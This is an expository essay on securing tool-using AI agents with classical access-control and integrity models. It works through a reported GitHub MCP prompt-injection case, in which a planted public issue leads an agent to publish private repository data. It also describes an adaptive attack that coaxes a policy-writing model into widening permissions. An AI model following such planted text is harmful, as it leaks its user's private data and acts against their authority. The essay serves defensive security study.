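# Classical access-control models and information-flow integrity for AI agents

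## The problem: an agent with valid permissions and untrusted input

In computer security, access control determines which people and programs may use which resources, and how. Information-flow integrity determines which data may affect other data or actions. Both date from the 1970s and were not designed for AI agents, but engineers now apply them to agents. An agent here is a language model that plans and calls tools on a user's behalf, for example to read a file or send a message.

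Agents are hard to secure because the text they read while working can change what they do next. An ordinary mail program displays a stranger's message without changing its behavior, but an agent may treat a sentence in the message as an instruction and act on it with the user's permissions.

### The agent loop

An agent works in a loop. The host, the ordinary software around the model, assembles a context from the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and a description of each available tool. The model reads the context, plans, and writes a structured request naming a tool and its arguments. The host runs the tool and appends the result to the context, which the model reads before planning again. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of agent security, describes this as a feedback loop in which each result updates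 the agent's beliefs about the world and the next plan is based on those beliefs.

The model by itself produces only text, and it acts on the world through tool calls. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) therefore takes the moment of the call as its unit of analysis. It defines a call as any request from the model that makes an outside system read, write, compute or send something, so the definition covers harmless-looking reads as well as payments. Reads matter because their results enter the same context as the user's request, and nothing in that context reliably separates instructions from data.

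In a prompt injection attack, an attacker plants instructions in content the agent will read, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes direct injection, which arrives in the user's own turn, from indirect injection, which arrives in a web page, a document or a tool result. It compares the problem with SQL injection, in which text from a web form ends up as part of a database command. Programmers solved that problem with parameterized queries, which fix the structure of the command before the form's text goes in. This works because SQL has a grammar that lets a parser tell commands from data. Natural language has no grammar that separates the two, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

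Better training and input filters reduce the number of successful attacks but don't put a limit on it. Narisetty and colleagues cite a test by a team led by Nasr of twelve published defences of this sort, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to the defence got past most of them over 90% of the time. Narisetty and colleagues also cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, a model the company has since replaced. In coding environments, an automated attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63.0% of the time with a hundred. Newer models may well do better, but some attacks would still succeed.

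### The reference monitor

If the model can't give a guarantee, a component outside it has to. The standard design is a reference monitor, which checks every tool call against a policy before the call takes effect. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out the reference monitor concept for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The threat it considered was a malicious user who had a legitimate account and could write programs.

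That report's terms still apply. A subject is an active entity, such as a user or a program. An object is anything a subject can access, such as data, a device or another program. An action is a kind of access, such as reading or writing. A policy defines which subjects may perform which actions on which objects. Anderson represents it as a matrix with a row for each subject, a column for each object and the allowed actions in the cells. An AI agent working for a particular user is a subject, files and mailboxes are objects, and each tool call is an action on an object.

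Anderson sets three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

- It must be tamperproof, since anyone who can alter it can switch the policy off.
- It must run on every access. If some programs escape the check, those programs become part of the security machinery and have to meet the same standard.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases.

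GCOS III, a Honeywell operating system of the day, failed these requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own part of memory, but it suspended that check for most of the operating system, even when the operating system was acting on a user's request. If the operating system itself is counted as the monitor, then the monitor had 200,000 or 300,000 instructions, far more than anyone could verify.

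The requirements carry over to agents with little adjustment. A tamperproof monitor has to sit outside the model, since hostile text can change what the model does. For complete coverage, it has to check every tool and any other route to the same effect, such as a shell command that reaches a service the agent also has a dedicated tool for. The size requirement favours a short deterministic program over a second language model acting as judge, which would also be open to injection.

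A monitor needs a policy to enforce, and the oldest advice on writing one is the principle of least privilege, which says that each program should have only the privilege it needs to do its job. *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics* (Saltzer, 1973) credits the principle to David J. Edwards of the National Security Agency. Policies protect confidentiality, which means that information doesn't reach people who have no right to it, and integrity, which means that nobody changes data or steers actions without the right to do so. Narisetty and colleagues list the assets at stake in an agent as the integrity of its consequential actions, such as writes, sends and payments, and the confidentiality of whatever data it can reach.

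### The GitHub case

GitHub hosts software projects in public and private repositories. Anyone with an account can open an issue on a public repository, typically to report a bug or make a suggestion. GitHub also offers a server that connects agents to its service through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving language models tools. In May 2025, the security company Invariant Labs showed how a stranger could use an issue to access private repositories.

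Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a demonstration that the researchers ran on their own test data. They set up an account with one public repository, which held a small Pac-Man game, and several private ones, which held personal projects. Acting as the attacker, they opened an issue on the game. They worded it as a suggestion for improving the project, but carrying it out meant gathering material from the owner's other repositories. Then, acting as the owner, they asked Claude 4 Opus, running in Claude Desktop, to look at the open issues.

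The agent read the planted issue and followed its instructions. It copied information from the private repositories into a pull request, a proposed change to the game's code that anyone could read. The pull request revealed the names of private projects, the owner's salary, and the owner's plan to move to South America.

No component had malfunctioned in the usual sense. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* notes that the demonstration used no bug in the server, and that the agent could see private material because it worked with the user's own account. Invariant Labs likewise calls the problem architectural and says that GitHub can't fix it with a server patch alone, and that any agent connected to the server is exposed, whatever its model. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but many users choose "Always Allow" and stop reviewing the calls. This confirmation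 step is a weak monitor by Anderson's second requirement, because a tired user can turn it off permanently.

MCP.Directory's *GitLost* reports that in July 2026 Noma Security disclosed a similar leak in GitHub's newer Agentic Workflows, again starting from a public issue and reaching private repositories.

Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, reads the case as an instance of what he calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send data out. Each element corresponds to a tool, so three tools are enough to reproduce the case:

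- `read_issue` fetches an issue from a public repository.
- `read_file` fetches a file from any repository the user can read, private ones included.
- `post_comment` publishes text under a public issue.

The last two come from Shi and colleagues, who present the leak as a comment containing a private file. The real leak was in a pull request, but both make the data public, and the comment is easier to follow.

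### Every call was within the rules

Suppose the monitor's policy lets the agent do what its user may do: read public issues, read the user's private files, and comment on public issues. In the attack, the agent calls the three tools in that order, and the policy allows each call.

In a run without an attack, the owner asks the agent to read a bug report and reply by pasting in a configuration file from a private repository. The file belongs to the owner, who is allowed to publish it. The agent makes the same three calls, possibly with identical arguments.

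| Call | Does the user hold the permission? | Origin of the call in the attack | Origin of the call in the honest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_issue` on a public issue | Yes | The user's request | The user's request |
| `read_file` on a private file | Yes | The planted text | The user's request |
| `post_comment` with the file's content | Yes | The planted text | The user's request |

A monitor that checks only subject, action and object can't distinguish the two runs, so it has to allow both or refuse both. Remembering the whole sequence of calls doesn't help, because the sequences match. Invariant Labs suggests a rule based on the sequence of calls, which limits an agent to one repository per session. The rule would have stopped the leak, but it would also stop the honest run. That tradeoff may be worthwhile in many deployments, but the rule forbids a combination of calls without any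 information about why the agent made them.

The agent has the authority to post in both runs, so the last call is permitted each time. The runs differ in whether the text influencing the agent should be allowed to cause that post. The classical monitor was built to check authority. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972), it checks each access against the rights of the user on whose behalf the program runs. *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles* (Bartoli) quotes the well-known 1975 formulation of complete mediation: "every access to every object must be checked for authority." These checks stop a program from exceeding its user's rights, but the GitHub agent never exceeded them.

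Surapani and colleagues make the same distinction with two graphs. A delegation graph records who holds authority and who passed it to whom, from the user through the organization that runs the agent to the agent and its tools. A provenance graph records where content came from and where it can go. A tool such as `read_issue` appears in both because the agent needs permission to use it and the text it returns is untrusted. They argue that the monitor should consult both graphs at each call, the first to check what authority is available and the second to check whether that authority may be used on the basis of the content that led to the call.

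The distinction also explains why we need an integrity model to address a leak. The GitHub leak breached confidentiality by making private data public, but it began as an integrity failure, when a stranger's text determined an action that the user should have controlled.

GitHub's own countermeasures take two approaches, inspecting outgoing data and restricting the agent's tools. In August 2025, GitHub described a scan of tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as access tokens (GitHub, 2025). The scan would probably have missed much of what Invariant Labs extracted, because a salary or a travel plan doesn't look like a token. In December, GitHub let users enable only the tools they need (GitHub, 2025). This applies least privilege and removes the danger when the job doesn't require all three tools, but an agent that answers bug reports from private documentation does require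 them.

The December release also added a lockdown mode, which limits what can influence the agent. According to GitHub's documentation, in public repositories it shows the agent only items from people who are allowed to change the code. This keeps a stranger's planted issue out of the context, but it also excludes strangers' genuine bug reports, which are a good part of what a public issue tracker is for. The filter has also had trouble meeting Anderson's third requirement. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-52644* (2026) records a flaw that caused some versions of the server to run the lockdown check with the wrong user's credentials.

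Shi and colleagues offer a more theoretical argument against fixed permissions, which seems weaker than the pair of runs above. They prove that no procedure can decide, for every possible agent, whether the agent will ever act outside its permission set. They construct an agent that performs a forbidden deletion exactly when a given computation halts, so a perfect verifier would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. This result limits prediction, but a reference monitor can wait for the forbidden call and refuse it. And in the GitHub case no call lies outside the permission set, so even an agent that provably stayed inside its permissions could have leaked the file.

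### Two families of models and three additions

Models of authority define which actions are allowed. Role-based access control (RBAC) attaches permissions to roles, attribute-based access control (ABAC) applies rules to the properties of each request, and capability systems issue unforgeable tokens that both name an object and grant the right to use it. Other models track or limit what data can influence. The Biba model, from the 1970s, keeps low-integrity data from affecting high-integrity objects, and information-flow control labels data and keeps those labels attached as programs combine the data.

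Shi and colleagues want a single decision to account for both authorization and trust. They see a mismatch between the two, because permissions stay fixed while the trustworthiness of what the agent has read changes. Their Belief-Intention-Permission (B-I-P) model, named for the stages of what an agent takes in, what it plans and what the system lets it do, adds three parts to a classical monitor. A belief label records a belief's source, integrity, age and the path it took to the agent. An intent justification lists the labelled beliefs that a planned action rests on. A trust function combines the strength of the evidence for a belief with the assurance of its source to produce a high or low trust value, which the monitor weighs against the risk of the action.

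## Roles, attributes and capabilities as checks on tool calls

A reference monitor needs a rule for deciding whether to allow each request. In the GitHub case, the agent could do whatever its user could do, which is a very loose rule. Role-based, attribute-based and capability-based access control all allow tighter rules. But to separate the attack from the honest run, a rule must use something that differs between them and that the stranger can't control. The obvious candidate is what the user asked the agent to do. The owner asked it to look at the open issues in the attack and to post a particular file in the honest run.

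### Roles

Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996), in *Role-Based Access Control Models*, defined the base model of RBAC, called RBAC0, with four sets: users $U$, roles $R$, permissions $P$ and sessions $S$. A session is one stretch of work by one user. Two relations and two functions connect the sets:

- $PA \subseteq P \times R$ assigns permissions to roles.
- $UA \subseteq U \times R$ assigns users to roles.
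- $user : S \to U$ gives the user behind each session, who stays the same throughout.
- $roles : S \to 2^R$ gives the roles active in a session. They must be roles that the session's user holds, and they can change while the session runs.

A session $s$ has the permissions $\bigcup_{r \in roles(s)} \{p \mid (p, r) \in PA\}$. The monitor allows a call if this set contains the permission the call needs.

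A session corresponds to a subject in Anderson's sense, so an agent working on one task fits the model as a session of its user. Users can apply least privilege by activating a powerful role only when a task requires it.

Suppose the owner of the Pac-Man game holds a triage role, which allows `read_issue` and `post_comment` on public repositories, and a developer role, which allows `read_file` on private ones. When the owner asks the agent to look at the open issues, the host opens a session with only the triage role. If the agent reads the planted text and tries to fetch a private file, the monitor refuses the call. But the honest run, in which the agent reads a private file to answer a bug report, needs both roles. With both active, an injection in the bug report can cause the agent to include a private file the owner never mentioned in its reply.

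This protection also depends on who activates the roles. RBAC0 leaves that to the user. If the host lets the agent choose instead, planted text can get the agent to activate the developer role and then read the file.

Sandhu and colleagues' more advanced models add role hierarchies and constraints. A constraint could make the two roles mutually exclusive, but that would also stop the honest run, as would a limit of one repository per session. Narrowing the roles, down to one per repository or per file, leads to what administrators call role explosion. Sandhu and colleagues place rules about the order of operations outside RBAC, such as the steps from a purchase requisition to a purchase order. They leave these rules to other models, including task-based authorization.

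### Attributes

ABAC replaces the role lookup with a rule over arbitrary properties. Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014), in *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations*, wrote a definition for US federal agencies on behalf of the standards institute NIST. Under it, the monitor decides a request from the attributes of the subject, the attributes of the object, the conditions in the environment, and policies over all of these. An attribute is a name with a value, such as a job title or a file's classification. Environment conditions include the time, the location and the current threat level. The guide gives no formula, but its definition amounts to a predicate $\pi$ that the monitor evaluates at each request:

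$$permit(s, a, o, e) = \pi(attr(s),\ a,\ attr(o),\ attr(e))$$

Here $s$ is the subject, $a$ the action, $o$ the object and $e$ the environment. In the guide's example, every nurse practitioner in the cardiology department may view the records of heart patients. A newly hired nurse gets access once someone records the job title, with no change to the rule. A role is an attribute of the subject, so Hu and colleagues call RBAC in some ways a special case of ABAC.

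The monitor re-evaluates the predicate on each tool call, so its decision can change when an attribute changes. This partly addresses Shi and colleagues' complaint that permissions stay fixed while the agent's inputs become less trustworthy. ABAC allows a host to record "has read a stranger's text" as a session attribute and write rules about it.

For the GitHub case, a host could set a `task` attribute from the owner's request before the agent starts, and a rule could allow `read_file` on private objects only when the task calls for private material. This gives about the same results as careful role activation. A better attribute would be whether each call came from the owner's request or from planted text. One short rule would then allow the honest run and stop the attack. ABAC can easily express that rule, but it is hard to find a component that can supply the attribute.

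The host can directly observe many attributes, such as the user's identity, the tool's name and arguments, whether a repository is public, and which tools have already returned results. It can't observe why the model chose a call. It could have the agent fill in an `origin` field, but then the planted text can instruct the agent to write "requested by the user". The monitor would then reach the wrong decision despite applying the rule correctly. According to Surapani and colleagues, where the host can't reliably supply a call's purpose or its untrusted source, an ABAC monitor either refuses too much or relies on attributes from the model it governs. A second model that infers the purpose is open to the same attack if it reads the same text.

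Attribute quality was a concern before AI agents. Hu and colleagues describe metaattributes, which are facts about attributes, such as a confidence score that combines the standing of the authority behind an attribute, the freshness of the information and how often someone validates it. A monitor can use such a score in its decision, much as B-I-P uses its trust value. Hu and colleagues also describe signing an object's attributes cryptographically to make later tampering detectable. However, a signature doesn't ensure that an attribute is correct, since a host could sign a purpose that an attacker had dictated.

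### Capabilities and the confused deputy

Habitat Chronicles (2017) traces the idea of capabilities to a 1966 paper by Dennis and Van Horn. A capability is a token that can be written as a pair $(o, A)$ of an object and a set of allowed actions. The monitor allows action $a$ on object $o$ if the caller presents a genuine token for $o$ with $a \in A$, without needing to look up who the caller is. A holder can pass a token on, and can first weaken it, or "attenuate" it, by removing actions or adding an expiry time.

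Role and attribute checks usually work with ambient authority, which applies to everything a program does because of who it runs as. The classic argument against ambient authority is Hardy's story in *The Confused Deputy* (1988) about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler let a user name a file to receive debugging output. UT Austin's lecture slides, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, explain that the compiler also updated the system's billing file, which recorded the processor time each job used. The compiler had permission to write to that file, but ordinary users did not. If a user named the billing file as the place for debugging output, the compiler overwrote the billing records. The operating system allowed this because it checked the compiler's permission rather than the user's.

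The compiler was a deputy with authority from both the user and the system, and it used the system's authority on a file name the user supplied. GNU's *confused deputy* attributes the problem to the separation of designation from authorization, since the user designated the file but the compiler supplied the authorization to write to it.

With capabilities, the user passes the compiler a token for the debugging file instead of a file name. A user without a token for the billing file can't pass one, so the attack fails. The compiler still holds its own billing token and uses it only for billing. It doesn't have to inspect file names or guess what the user intends, because the requester supplies the authority along with the request.

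The GitHub agent is in the same position as the compiler, because it uses its owner's authority to open a private file named in a stranger's text. Surapani and colleagues describe a longer example of the same problem. A user authorizes an agent to summarize invoices from an inbox. One message asks for a payment, and the agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that its own job was read-only. The payment service receives a valid credential and makes the payment. If the first agent had held only a token for reading the inbox, it would have had no payment authority to pass on, and the sub-agent would have needed to get that authority from somewhere else.

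In the GitHub case, the host would issue tokens for each task based on the owner's request. For "look at the open issues", it would issue tokens to read and comment on the game's issues. The planted text could still name a private file, but the agent would have no token for it. For the honest run, the host would add a token to read the one configuration file. The agent still couldn't open any other private file, even if the bug report contained an injection.

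Surapani and colleagues write that strict capability discipline leaves no confused deputy, because untrusted text can't borrow unrelated authority. This protection doesn't cover authority the agent needs for the same task. The compiler's programmer could specify in the code which token to use for each job, but an agent holds all its tokens in one place, and the model decides which to use after reading everything in the context. Suppose the owner wants the agent to consult the configuration file but not publish it. The agent needs both the read token and the comment token, and an injection can get the agent to use them together to publish the file.

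A broad token brings back the original problem. Surapani and colleagues note that a capability for "email API" still gives the agent too much, and that ordinary access scopes such as `email.send` don't specify a recipient or a task. Such a token authorizes every recipient, but a separate argument designates the actual one, and planted text can supply that argument. A token covering all of the owner's repositories has the same defect.

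| Policy | Attack, when the owner asked only to look at issues | Honest run | Attack, when the owner asked to post the configuration file |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of the user's permissions | Leaks | Works | Leaks |
| RBAC, developer role on only when the task needs it | Stopped | Works | Leaks |
| ABAC, rule on a task attribute set by the host | Stopped | Works | Leaks, unless the rule also names the file |
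| Capabilities for one file and one issue | Stopped | Works | Stopped for all other files |
| One token for all the user's repositories | Leaks | Works | Leaks |

The better rows all depend on the host being able to turn the owner's request into roles, attributes or tokens. That was easy here because the owner named a file. A request such as "triage these tickets" gives a goal but doesn't list the permitted operations, so something has to infer them. If a model infers them, it should do so before anything from a stranger enters its context.

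### Progent and its re-test

Progent, a system from 2025, applies least privilege to individual tool calls. Its policies are rules about tool names and arguments, and it checks every call against them outside the agent's model. The check is deterministic, but by default a language model writes the policy for each task and can widen it as tool results come in. The Progent paper reports that attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents everyday tasks and plants prompt injections in the data they read.

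Narisetty and colleagues tested whether this holds when the attacker knows about the defence. They ran the agent on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, and used the same model to write Progent's policies. They took the first eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo applications, combined them with every injection for that application, and repeated the study three times. Their adaptive attack presented the malicious action as a harmless step that someone had already authorized, to persuade the policy-writing model to add it to the allowed list.

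| Application | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Progent | Attack success, Progent, adaptive attack | Tasks completed under attack, no defence | Tasks completed under attack, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

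The banking results are the most encouraging, since Progent stopped nine-tenths of the attacks without reducing the number of completed tasks. On Slack, the agent completed fewer than half as many tasks as before, so part of the gain in security may come from the agent doing less. The defended runs also made about fifteen times as many model calls per task. The workspace results can't be used to evaluate Progent, because the small model didn't follow the injected instructions there even without a defence.

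The adaptive attack did worse on average than the standard one, which may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that its milder wording, written to reassure the policy model, also made the agent less likely to obey. On banking, the adaptive attack did better by 1.8 points. Narisetty and colleagues put that rise within one standard deviation, but it is larger than either of the deviations they report, 0.7 and 1.3.

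They call their results preliminary and haven't had them peer reviewed, and their company builds this type of security tool. They tried one hand-written attack template and no automated optimization against the model's internals. They also didn't test attacks that use only calls the policy allows. The GitHub attack is one of these whenever the task requires all three tools, so they haven't run the experiment most relevant to our example.

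### AgentCap

*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) controls an agent's MCP tool calls with capabilities in the form of signed tokens. For each proposed call, a wrapper around the tools requests a token from a policy engine, and a separate gateway verifies it before the tool runs. The token specifies the agent, session, action, resource, expiry time and number of permitted uses. In the paper's banking policy, a token for sending money lasts thirty seconds and works once.

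The policy engine issues a token only if all seven of these conditions hold:

- The engine hasn't sandboxed the agent for earlier misbehaviour.
- The requested capability exists in the policy's catalogue.
- Security-sensitive arguments have acceptable provenance.
- The declared intent is on the capability's list of permitted intents.
- The agent's trust score reaches the capability's threshold.
- The agent already holds tokens for any prerequisites, such as checking the balance before sending money.
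- The new token wouldn't complete a forbidden combination with others in the session.

The intent condition is an ABAC rule whose attribute comes from the model being governed. The agent chooses an intent from a fixed list, such as `pay_bill` or `send_payment`, and an agent compromised by an injection can choose `pay_bill` as easily as any other agent. Suresh and Gao say that the model supplies the intent and that the stated intent doesn't prove good behaviour. The condition ties a token to a declared purpose, so that the agent can't obtain the token for one purpose and use it for another.

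AgentCap checks the provenance condition against its own record of the values that arrive from each source, so the check doesn't depend on what the agent reports about itself. The policy's author marks the user's instruction and certain application fields as trusted, and free text from tools as untrusted. When a call contains a protected argument, such as the recipient of a payment, AgentCap refuses the call if the value came only from untrusted content. An attacker's account number in a transaction record fails this check, while an account number in the user's request passes, even if it also appears in a document. CaMeL, an earlier system, also checks where values come from at the time of the call.

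If the file path were a protected argument, this condition would separate our two runs, because the path appears in the owner's request in the honest run but only in the planted issue in the attack. The condition also refuses some honest calls. For example, a user may ask the agent to pay an attached invoice without typing the recipient's account number, so the number comes only from an untrusted document. The condition also covers only the arguments that the author lists. The sample banking policy protects the recipient but not the amount, so an injection that inflates a payment to a legitimate recipient would pass.

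AgentCap gives each agent a trust score that starts at 0.8, falls by 30% at each anomaly and recovers slowly. A refused call counts as an anomaly. The sample policy requires a score of at least 0.8 to send money, so a single refusal at the starting score lowers it to 0.56 and blocks new payments. Under the paper's recovery rule, the agent would need 79 normal outcomes to get back to 0.8. An attacker who can't steal money could therefore still stop a user's payments by provoking one forbidden call.

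Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, another injection benchmark, with 949 and 1,054 attack cases respectively.

| Benchmark and model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, AgentCap | Tasks completed under attack, no defence | Tasks completed under attack, AgentCap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 73.6% | 74.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0.0% | 75.7% | 75.0% |
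| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 74.1% | 62.2% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0.0% | 73.0% | 65.4% |

Each figure comes from a single run against the benchmarks' ready-made attacks. The zeros for GPT-5.4 are a weaker guarantee than they appear. GPT-4o's remaining failures came from unprotected arguments, untrusted fields that the policy's author forgot to label, and attacks that needed only a misleading text answer to succeed. If both models ran under the same frozen policies, as the paper's description suggests, the same gaps existed for GPT-5.4, but the benchmarks' attacks didn't get it to exploit them.

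On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, AgentCap completed 78.4% of tasks when there was no attack, against 68.0% for Progent. AgentCap had an advantage in this comparison because its developers wrote the policies by hand after reading descriptions of the benchmark's tasks, while Progent had to generate its policies as it went. A company whose users make unpredictable requests would be closer to Progent's situation.

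### Smaller authority or smarter decisions

Intent fields, trust scores and policy-writing models are all meant to make each decision better informed. In *The Agent Access Model*, a post on Cloudflare's blog, Silverlock argues for reducing the agent's capability instead, "so there is less to judge in the first place." The same text that an attacker uses to mislead the agent can also distort the system's estimate of the agent's intent. That text can't restore a removed permission, and an operator can inspect the remaining permissions before the task starts.

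In his design, each type of task has a template. When a task begins, the system limits the agent to the permissions that the template, the user and the agent's service all share, and this limit can't be raised until the task ends. If logs show that a template is too narrow, a policy owner must approve any change, which applies only to later tasks. Progent, by default, lets the policy widen during a task, and Narisetty and colleagues' adaptive attack targeted this behavior.

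The ceiling can also drop during a task, through what Silverlock calls the Trust Ratchet. His example is an agent that reconciles a company's accounts each night. It fetches a report from a payment processor and compares it with two ledgers, and it can also open support cases with the processor. When the sensitive report arrives, the host withholds it from the model until every enforcement point has removed the agent's access to the processor and its support desk. Later, the agent follows an injected instruction in a ledger and tries to attach the full account history to a support case, but the call fails. The agent can still post a summary to the finance channel, but only in a fixed format of statuses and totals, without free text.

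The ratchet would stop both the GitHub leak and the honest run, since reading a private file would remove `post_comment` before the agent saw the contents. The accounting agent avoids this problem because its useful output fits a fixed format, unlike a reply to a bug report. Silverlock accepts that a coarse ratchet also blocks harmless work. He presents a reference architecture without measurements, and Cloudflare sells network services of the kind it calls for, so how often this happens in practice is an open question. His argument seems right to me for routine jobs with predictable outputs, where removing a permission the task never needed is easier than supervising its use.

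### Does the halting problem rule out fixed permissions?

A monitor can enforce permissions by refusing forbidden calls as the agent makes them, without predicting what the agent will ask to do. Shi and colleagues argue from the halting problem that permissions set in advance must fail, however broad or narrow they are, but their proof rules out only a perfect advance check on the agent's requests.

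That reply applies to every agent, including the one constructed for the proof, as long as every call passes through the monitor and the monitor can determine whether the call is permitted. For a finite list of permissions, this only requires a lookup.

Shi and colleagues extend the argument to permissions that depend on context. They argue that a harmless command that lists files may come before one that deletes them, so checking only the current step misses the danger, and looking ahead means predicting everything the agent will do. But the monitor can allow the listing and refuse the deletion when the agent attempts it, without predicting either. If the danger lies in a combination of calls, such as reading a private file and then posting a comment, the monitor can record past calls and refuse the one that would complete the combination. It can't enforce a requirement that something good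 eventually happens, such as the agent answering the user, because refusing a call doesn't make that happen.

Their better point is that a permission set cannot distinguish between legitimate and malicious uses of the same permission. An agent with permission to read email can use it to summarize meeting notes or to collect password-reset links. The GitHub example has the same problem, which would remain even if the halting problem were solvable. They add that no procedure can decide in general whether a given input makes an agent depart from its intended behaviour, and this counts against a perfect injection filter. A monitor can avoid having to decide this by assuming that any untrusted text the agent has read may have influenced its next call. The assumption is safe, but it makes the monitor treat the attack and the honest run in the GitHub example alike, since both begin with an issue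 written by a stranger.

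## Biba integrity and information-flow control

A monitor that treats everything an agent has read as a possible influence on its next call enforces an integrity policy. Kenneth Biba developed the best-known policies of this type for a US Air Force project to build a secure version of Multics, a shared operating system. They appear in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977). Existing military rules controlled who could read secret data, and Biba wanted rules to protect important data from corruption.

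Biba's example is a database of interstate transport routes. Many ordinary programs read it, so it can't be secret, but emergency logistics depend on it, so almost nobody should be able to change it. He distinguishes direct sabotage, such as overwriting the database, from indirect sabotage, in which a program uses bad data or a bad routine that someone else supplied. Prompt injection is indirect sabotage. Access control lists don't help much against it, because they govern direct changes and, as MITRE points out, can't be used to say anything precise about indirect ones.

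### Is a tool call a write or an invocation?

In Biba's model, every subject $s$ and object $o$ has an integrity level, written $il(s)$ or $il(o)$. An object's level reflects how much damage sabotaging it could do, and a person's level reflects how much the organization trusts them not to commit sabotage. A subject can observe an object, modify an object, or invoke another subject, which means asking it to do something. The GitHub example needs only two levels, with untrusted (U) below trusted (T). The owner's request and private files are trusted, and the stranger's issue is untrusted.

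Calls to `read_issue` and `read_file` observe the issue and the file. `post_comment` is harder to classify, but if it counts as a write to the thread, a rule against modifying higher-level objects can't stop the leak. The thread under a public issue is untrusted because anyone can write in it, and Biba's rules let every subject modify untrusted objects.

The call is better modeled as an invocation. Biba's rule is that $s_1$ may invoke $s_2$ only if $il(s_2) \le il(s_1)$. He treats invocation as a special case of modification, since a subject's state changes when another subject invokes it. The `post_comment` tool publishes under the owner's name, so the host can make it a trusted subject, which an untrusted agent can't invoke. A tool's level then depends on what it can do with the owner's authority, not on the low integrity of the place where its output appears.

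In Biba's model, an ordinary subroutine call consists of two invocations, the call and the return, so each side needs the right to invoke the other. Under the rule above, both sides must therefore have the same integrity level. A trusted agent could ask an untrusted sub-agent to summarize a web page but could never get the summary back. A host can avoid this by treating the summary as an object with its own integrity level that the agent observes.

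### Three policies

Strict integrity is the policy people usually mean by "the Biba model". It fixes all levels in advance and adds two rules to the one on invocation:

$$s \text{ observes } o \Rightarrow il(s) \le il(o) \qquad\qquad s \text{ modifies } o \Rightarrow il(o) \le il(s)$$

These rules are often called "no read down" and "no write up". The host has to choose the agent's level before the run. A trusted agent can't read the stranger's issue, so both the attack and the honest run fail at their first call. An untrusted agent can read both the issue and the private file, because the policy allows reading upward, but it can't invoke `post_comment`.

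The low-water-mark policy keeps the rules on modifying and invoking. It lets a subject read anything and adjusts the subject's level afterwards:

$$il'(s) = \min(il(s),\ il(o))$$

The agent starts out trusted and becomes untrusted when it reads the issue. It can still read the private file, but it can no longer post. It could have posted before reading the issue, so a host can get more work out of the agent by first scheduling the steps that require it to be trusted.

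The ring policy also keeps the rules on modifying and invoking, but it fixes the levels and puts no limit on reading. The agent stays trusted and all three calls succeed, so the private file leaks. MITRE says each program under this policy must validate what it reads, and program verification must show that it does. Nobody can verify a language model this way, so the ring policy offers little more than a check on authority for an agent.

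| Policy | Read the issue | Read the private file | Post the comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict integrity, trusted agent | Refuses | Run has ended | Run has ended |
| Strict integrity, untrusted agent | Allows | Allows | Refuses |
| Low-water-mark | Allows, and lowers the agent to U | Allows | Refuses |
| Ring | Allows | Allows | Allows |

Each row applies equally to the attack and the honest run, because the calls and the levels are the same in both.

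Strict integrity and low-water-mark also block longer routes. Suppose subjects $s_1, \dots, s_n$ pass data along a chain, with each $s_i$ observing $o_i$ and then modifying $o_{i+1}$. After the observation, $il(s_i) \le il(o_i)$ under either policy. The modification requires $il(o_{i+1}) \le il(s_i)$. Together, these inequalities give $il(o_{n+1}) \le il(o_1)$, so data never reaches an object with a higher integrity level than its source. An agent that has read the planted issue can leave only an untrusted note for another agent, and under low-water-mark the other agent becomes untrusted on reading it. The first agent also cannot pass a payment request to a trusted finance agent, because the invocation rule forbids it.

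MITRE recommended strict integrity for Multics, and the ring policy where strict integrity was too cumbersome. Low-water-mark gives similar protection to strict integrity, but a subject that reads lower-integrity data can lose access to objects it needs, and the only way to recover is to restart it. An audit version of low-water-mark blocks nothing and records the lowest level of data that could have affected each object. An owner could use it to find out which comments a stranger may have influenced, but only after the agent had published them.

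As MITRE acknowledges, these policies do little about honest mistakes. A trusted agent that has read nothing untrusted can paste the wrong private file into a comment and still pass every check.

### Labels on data

Biba's levels apply to whole subjects and objects. *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) set out a more general theory, in which labels can apply to anything down to a single program variable. In today's notation, $A \sqsubseteq B$ means that information labelled $A$ may flow to a place labelled $B$. The join, $A \sqcup B$, is the label of anything computed from data labelled $A$ and data labelled $B$.

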